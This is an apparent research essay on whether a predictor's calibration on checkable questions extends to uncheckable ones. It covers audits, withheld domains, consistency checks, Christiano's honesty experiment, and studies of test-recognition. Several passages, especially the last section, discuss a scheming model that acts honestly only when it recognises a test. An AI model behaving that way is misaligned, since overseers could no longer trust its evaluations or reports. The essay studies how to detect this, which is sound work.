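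Denying that networks have anything like a goal slot also weakens the case for trusting a predictor. If a model is a collection of habits that each apply in certain contexts, as Belrose and Pope suggest, it is less likely to pursue a secret plan across all those contexts. But it is also less likely to have one general way of weighing evidence, so its good calibration on chemistry is weaker evidence of good calibration on motives. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that loose collections of habits could predict people at a human level, since that should require some real optimisation. If they are right, a capable predictor is more likely to have a general method that carries over to uncheckable questions, and also more likely to have the machinery that a schemer would use.

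## Testing calibration on questions outside the checked set

A user who doesn't want to depend on a prior can try to check more questions. One kind of test needs no assumption about what training favours, but it works only for questions that somebody could in principle settle. For other questions, testing can replace only part of the prior.

### Choosing the questions after the answers

Suppose a predictor answers a million questions in ordinary use, and an auditor then draws 1,000 of them at random and has investigators find the true answers. Because the predictor answered before the draw, it cannot have treated the drawn questions differently from the others. Even if it had an exception clause such as "be careful if somebody will check this", it could not have known which questions would be drawn.

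Sampling theory does the rest. Let r be the share of all the claims that the predictor gets wrong, and r̂ the share it gets wrong among the n audited ones. Hoeffding's inequality states that, for any margin ε,

Pr(|r̂ − r| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.043 when n is 1,000. At 95% confidence, the observed error rate is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true one. To test calibration, the auditor can draw the 1,000 claims from those to which the predictor gave a 90% probability. If 880 are true, the share of true claims in the whole group is probably between 83.7% and 92.3%, which is compatible with calibration. If only 800 are true, the predictor is almost certainly overconfident.

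The bound holds however the predictor works, so it applies to a schemer as well as to an honest system. But a margin of one point takes about 18,400 audits. The bound also applies only to the average across all questions. If 1% of the questions are about motives, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them, and the margin for ten audits is 43 points. An auditor who cares about motives has to draw a separate random sample from those questions.

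An audit can cover questions that are difficult but possible to check. If investigators spend a month in the archives on each sampled question, the result applies to every question that a month in the archives would have settled, including the 999,000 that nobody looked into.

An audit does not cover claims that the investigators are unable to settle. Suppose they can settle only 900 of the 1,000 drawn claims and find 45 of those false. The share of false claims in the whole sample could be anything from 4.5% to 14.5%, depending on how many of the other 100 are false. More audits would not narrow this range, because the investigators would still be unable to settle the same tenth of the questions.

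One also can't safely apply a guarantee from one set of questions to a neighbouring set. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, chosen to keep the error rate below a limit. With a threshold set on one multiple-choice benchmark, the system could answer only 28.8% of the questions in another, compared with 69.5% when the threshold was set on the second benchmark. When the threshold was transferred between two collections of open-ended trivia questions, none of the four methods tried allowed the system to answer any questions. The paper concludes that certifying a new domain requires labelled examples from that domain, which are unavailable when nobody can check the answers.

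### Keeping whole domains out of training

Developers can get weaker evidence about such domains by withholding all the answers in some checkable domain during training and then testing the predictor there. How much a pass is worth depends on the rivals. Suppose an observer gives general calibration a probability of one half and divides the other half equally among ten rivals, each of which fails in exactly one of ten domains. Each rival starts at 5%. If the predictor passes a decisive test in eight domains, two rivals remain, and the probability of general calibration rises to

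0.5 / (0.5 + 2 × 0.05) = 83%.

If nobody can ever test the tenth domain, the best possible record is nine passes. The probability of general calibration is then 0.5 / 0.55, or 91%, and no further testing can raise it.

This ceiling depends entirely on the prior. An observer might reasonably think failure is more likely where nothing corrects it, and give the rival that fails in the untestable domain 25% instead of 5%. The ceiling is then 0.5 / 0.75, or 67%. If that rival gets the entire remaining 50%, the ceiling is 50%, and passing all nine tests doesn't change the observer's confidence.

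Tests on withheld domains can still inform the prior odds, because an uncheckable domain looks much like a withheld one during training. Neither supplies labels. If developers train ten predictors, each with a different domain withheld, and all ten are calibrated on their withheld domains, this is good evidence that the training method extends calibration to unlabelled domains in general. However, this evidence is about the method rather than the deployed predictor, which will probably have trained on all ten domains and is a different function from any of those tested.

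Developers can also test a predictor on questions whose answers aren't available yet. This is more reliable than withholding known answers, because next year's events cannot leak into this year's training data. Some questions that nobody can check now will become checkable later. For example, a predictor could estimate what a minister intended while the minister's diaries are sealed, and historians could score the estimate when the archive opens. A predictor that is careless about motives, or about anything else people can't check today, would do badly on such a test. But the intentions of ministers who kept diaries may be easier to estimate than those of ministers who left no record, so a good score on the first group is only partial evidence about the second.

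### Checking answers against one another

We can detect some errors without knowing the truth by checking whether a predictor's probabilities are consistent. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 100%. Two paraphrases of a claim must get the same probability. The probability of "A and B" must equal the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A.

Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 90% to each of 100 uncheckable claims and 30% to each of their negations. Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so 100 of the 200 statements are true, but the probabilities add up to 120. The predictor must therefore be miscalibrated on that set, and testers can prove this without knowing which claims are true.

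*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures such a violation by the profit a trader could make from it. In the example, a trader who replaced 90% and 30% with 82% and 18% would gain about 0.067 points on a logarithmic scoring rule whether the claim was true or false. The paper also shows that the negation check works like a paraphrase check. Giving the negation 30% implies 70% for the claim, which conflicts with the stated 90% just as a different answer to a reworded question would.

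Passing these checks is weaker evidence of calibration than failing them is of miscalibration. For example, the predictor that squares the odds on questions about motives turns 90% into 98.8% and the negation's 10% into 1.2%. The two still add up to 100%, and it treats all paraphrases alike, so it passes both of those checks. But it fails the check on conjunctions. If A has a probability of 90%, and B has a probability of 90% given A, then "A and B" should have 81%. The predictor turns these into 98.8%, 98.8% and 94.8%, but the first two imply 97.6% for "A and B".

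A more thorough distortion would pass even that, because the laws of probability restrict only how answers relate to one another. A predictor could start with the correct probability of every complete course of events, square these numbers and rescale them to add up to one. The result is a probability distribution, so it satisfies every law of probability, but it gives too much weight to whatever was already most likely. An evaluation simulator would also pass if its checker held coherent views.

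*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), which tested how language models put risks into words, gives an example of the difference. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for calibration when describing how likely an event was, and two Qwen3 models scored 0.78 and 0.70, but the other models were generally miscalibrated. No model scored above 0.40 when conveying how uncertain an estimate was.

Consistency checks are more useful when they connect an uncheckable claim to a checkable one. If the minister's intention to keep a promise would have guaranteed an entry in the treasury ledger, a coherent predictor must give the entry at least as high a probability as the intention. Suppose it gives many such intentions a probability of 98.8%, but historians find the entries only 95% of the time. Then at most 95% of the intentions were real, so the predictor is overconfident about them too. This test can't be applied to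 claims that imply nothing anyone can look up.

### Christiano's experiment on honesty

Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) proposed testing whether a system trained to answer honestly where people can check also does so where they can't. In its example, a language model has learned to predict both English and French text. Researchers train it to answer questions in English about French sentences, pretending that people can check only its answers about grammar and word meanings. Bilingual speakers then grade its answers about tone.

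The model already uses tone to predict what comes next in a French text, so it must have some information about tone. If it answered questions about tone badly, the likely fault would be in reporting that information. Most experiments on generalisation can't distinguish this fault from lacking the information. Because tone may be harder than grammar, Christiano suggested comparing two models on the same category, one trained on that category and one not.

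Christiano guessed that training on grammar and word meanings alone would fail, but that the odds would improve if people also rewarded plausible answers about tone. Somebody who knows no French can still see that a question about tone calls for a remark about the author's mood, not a translation of some other word. Stricter checks would eliminate more wrong answers, until only true answers and very convincing fabrications could pass. Since the model had to answer truthfully about grammar and meanings anyway, doing the same for tone might be the easiest thing to learn. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

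The design deliberately uses only three to five categories because the situation that matters has only a few large jumps in difficulty. The jumps go from questions people answer quickly, to ones they get right with careful thought, to ones where only a very thorough analysis finds the mistakes, to ones they never get right. Success across a thousand similar topics would provide little evidence about the last jump.

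Christiano also saw a weakness in the French example. The training text contains many honest explanations of French and few convincing fake ones, so a model might succeed by imitating the honest ones. No such examples exist for things that no human knows. A model that had learned StarCraft by playing, without reading about it, would be a better test subject.

Christiano proposed a grid in which honest answers are trained in some categories and tested in another, but later work on honesty has mostly taken a different form. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to stop language models from stating things they believe to be false, across a range of settings. The best methods were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on generic examples that discourage deception. The fine-tuning result is encouraging because the examples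 were not about the particular lies being tested. The closest work to Christiano's grid is a group of recent experiments that train a model's confidence on one subject and measure it on another.

### From one subject to another

Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) made the calibration of language models a standard research topic. Much of the evidence came from multiple-choice questions. Recent studies use harder tests, and their results are mixed.

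*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to state its confidence using only mathematics problems, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The model answered very few correctly, but its calibration was much better than before the training and rivalled that of much larger systems such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper concludes that calibration is a skill a model can learn separately from knowledge. *CALIBER* (2026) also trained on mathematics and found lower calibration error on graduate science questions and trivia in models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, though it treats SimpleQA as a more extreme change that needs separate interpretation. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested a smaller change, from one collection of factual questions to another. Its new method had a calibration error of 0.067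 on the second collection, compared with 0.085 for standard preference training.

Other researchers trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer will be correct. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that these probes worked reasonably well on new datasets in the same domain, but those trained on factual knowledge did not consistently work on mathematics. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reported a similar negative result for factual recall, logic and mathematics, and concluded that models do not appear to have a universal internal representation of confidence.

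These findings bear on whether calibration in one subject is evidence of calibration in another. If a single computation produced a model's confidence on every subject, a probe that detected it in one subject should also work in the others. The probes' failure to do so suggests several computations that overlap only in part. However, *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) found that the relationship between a model's confidence in each word it generates and the word's chance of being correct was fairly stable across settings. A general set of instructions therefore worked almost as well for calibration as examples from the target domain. The relationship may still vary across settings for whole answers, even if it is stable for individual words.

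Training for calibration improves calibration in new subjects but does not make it reliable there. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, observe that recent training methods of this kind still leave models overconfident when the questions differ from those in training. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) says that the main limitation of every method that calibrates language models group by group is the need for data that represent the target domain. It also suggests a partial remedy based on a model's written reasoning, which may contain signs that mean the same thing in every domain. For example, a remark that somebody could misuse an answer is a sign of danger in both a trivia quiz and a home project. Such remarks could help a guardrail, as long as the model writes them down.

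Every subject in these studies has an answer key, so the studies cover only those of the ten domains that can be tested, and some of the models fail even on those.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Questions that people cannot check are often harder than questions they can check, so calibration errors that grow with difficulty matter more than those that vary by subject. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their analysis and tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. Across all the question sets, the models reported an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time.

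They also built a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the correct probability for each guess, so the model's confidence can be scored without waiting for actual deaths. On the 1-year version, average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. On the 20-year version, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose by 46.3 percentage points between the two versions, only 56% of the 82.4-point rise in the true probability.

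A predictor like this applies one rule to every question, but the rule adjusts too little for difficulty. If developers adjusted its confidence to be right on average for checked questions, and uncheckable questions were harder, it would be overconfident about the uncheckable ones. Psychologists have long known that people show the same pattern, which can arise simply because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy.

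The pattern is much weaker in some models. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037 on LifeEval, against 0.150 for the other six, and their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the true probability, against 0.48. This is some reason to expect better calibration from more capable systems. But the difficulty of LifeEval's questions is obvious, since anyone can see that guessing within one year is harder than guessing within twenty.

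Newer models still have trouble when the difficulty is less obvious. *DERELAB* (2026) tested reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Gemma-4-31B scored close to zero, which is nearly perfect, on easy problems of any length. On long, hard ones it scored 0.201, not far from the 0.25 that a model would get by always answering 50%. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models take a graduate economics exam and rate the difficulty of each task from 1 to 10. The models could identify the hardest tasks, but among the rest their ratings barely tracked their own success.

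### How later training changes confidence

A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but hasn't yet been trained further to follow instructions or to reason. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They drew many answers to each question, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step before answering. Instruction-trained models were not reliably calibrated either.

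Their explanation is that correcting miscalibration is an easy way to reduce prediction loss. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a group of questions and right on 60% of them. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its loss by about 0.033 bits per question, and training should make such a simple correction. The theory predicts calibration on questions where the model can accurately estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each possible answer.

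This mechanism can produce calibration without anyone explicitly training for it. However, it corrects overconfidence only on questions whose answers occur in the training text, because overconfidence on other questions doesn't increase the loss. When the text repeats a popular mistake, a model minimizes its loss by matching its confidence to how often the text makes that mistake, rather than to how likely the claim is to be true.

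Training a model by rewarding correct answers can worsen its calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with verifiable answers. On a competition exam, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to how benchmarks are scored. Most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing with confidence.

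The damage is uneven. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same mixture of problems. One version imitated a stronger model's correct solutions, another used reinforcement learning, and a third used "on-policy distillation", in which the model writes its own solutions and the stronger model supplies the target probabilities for each word. They measured confidence before and after the reasoning on four mathematics benchmarks. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a solved problem had a higher initial confidence than an unsolved one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other columns give accuracy when a vote among the model's attempts decides the answer.

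| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | All attempts vote | Most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model was more confident at the start about the problems it would fail, but its confidence in finished solutions became the most useful of the four. Distillation had the opposite effect. AUROC measures only whether confidence ranks the problems correctly, so a model can score well even if all its confidence estimates are too high. Even so, the experiment shows that a good result for one way of reading a model's confidence doesn't guarantee a good result for another, or for the same model after more training.

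Developers may be able to limit this by keeping the confidence estimate separate from the main model. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) describes a companion trained to judge a main model's answers. When the researchers moved the companion between checkpoints of the main model, AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893 and calibration error between 0.092 and 0.119. The companion transferred less well when the main model's internal representations had changed more.

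### When a model can recognise a test

All these measurements assume that a model treats test questions as it would treat real ones, and that assumption is getting weaker. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports replaying more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks with simulated tools. The model's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports a further increase in signs of such awareness. In the earlier card, OpenAI recommends treating a test in which the model reasons about its grading much like a test whose questions leaked into the training data.

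Models' written reasoning probably understates how often they can tell a test from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues, with one prompt in each pair telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They computed the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of prompt and used it as a direction along which to score other prompts. In every model, at the best layer, the score separated real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7, yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign that it had noticed a test. In the two models whose training stages they could compare, the distinction was already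 present in the base version.

An AUROC of 0.7 is far from perfect, and benchmark questions differ from ordinary conversation in style, which might account for part of the separation. Researchers also disagree about how evaluation awareness changes with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that it grows as a power law, while Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared 11 models and found no simple law that holds for all families. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models detect tests by the format of the prompt, whereas larger ones often recognize them by reasoning, so disguising the format will not be enough to hide a test from larger models.

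Many networks already compute whether they are being tested, so in the simplicity argument an exception clause can name this condition briefly. If naming the condition takes three bits and naming the distortion takes another three, the exception adds six bits, and the odds against it are 2^6, or 64 to 1. The studies do not measure whether networks also compute "could anybody ever check this?", which depends on the claim and not on the occasion. But a model that can infer from context that somebody is grading it should easily infer that nobody will check a claim about a dead minister's intentions. These abilities do not show that the model's calibration changes between checkable and uncheckable questions, though they remove one reason for thinking that such a change would be complicated.

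A passed test is also weaker evidence if the predictor can recognise tests. Suppose that, in the ten-domain example, the observer moves 5 of the 50 points assigned to the rivals to the possibility that the predictor is calibrated when it recognises a test and overconfident otherwise. Even if all ten domains were testable and the predictor passed every test, the probability of general calibration could not rise above 0.5 / 0.55, or 91%. This new rival has the same effect as a domain that nobody can test.

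Auditors can check for this rival by drawing their questions from ordinary use after the predictor has answered them, so that it has no test to recognise when it answers. Developers can do much the same with withheld domains by waiting for real users to ask about them and scoring the answers later. A predictor that behaves differently on claims that can never be settled would still pass both checks.
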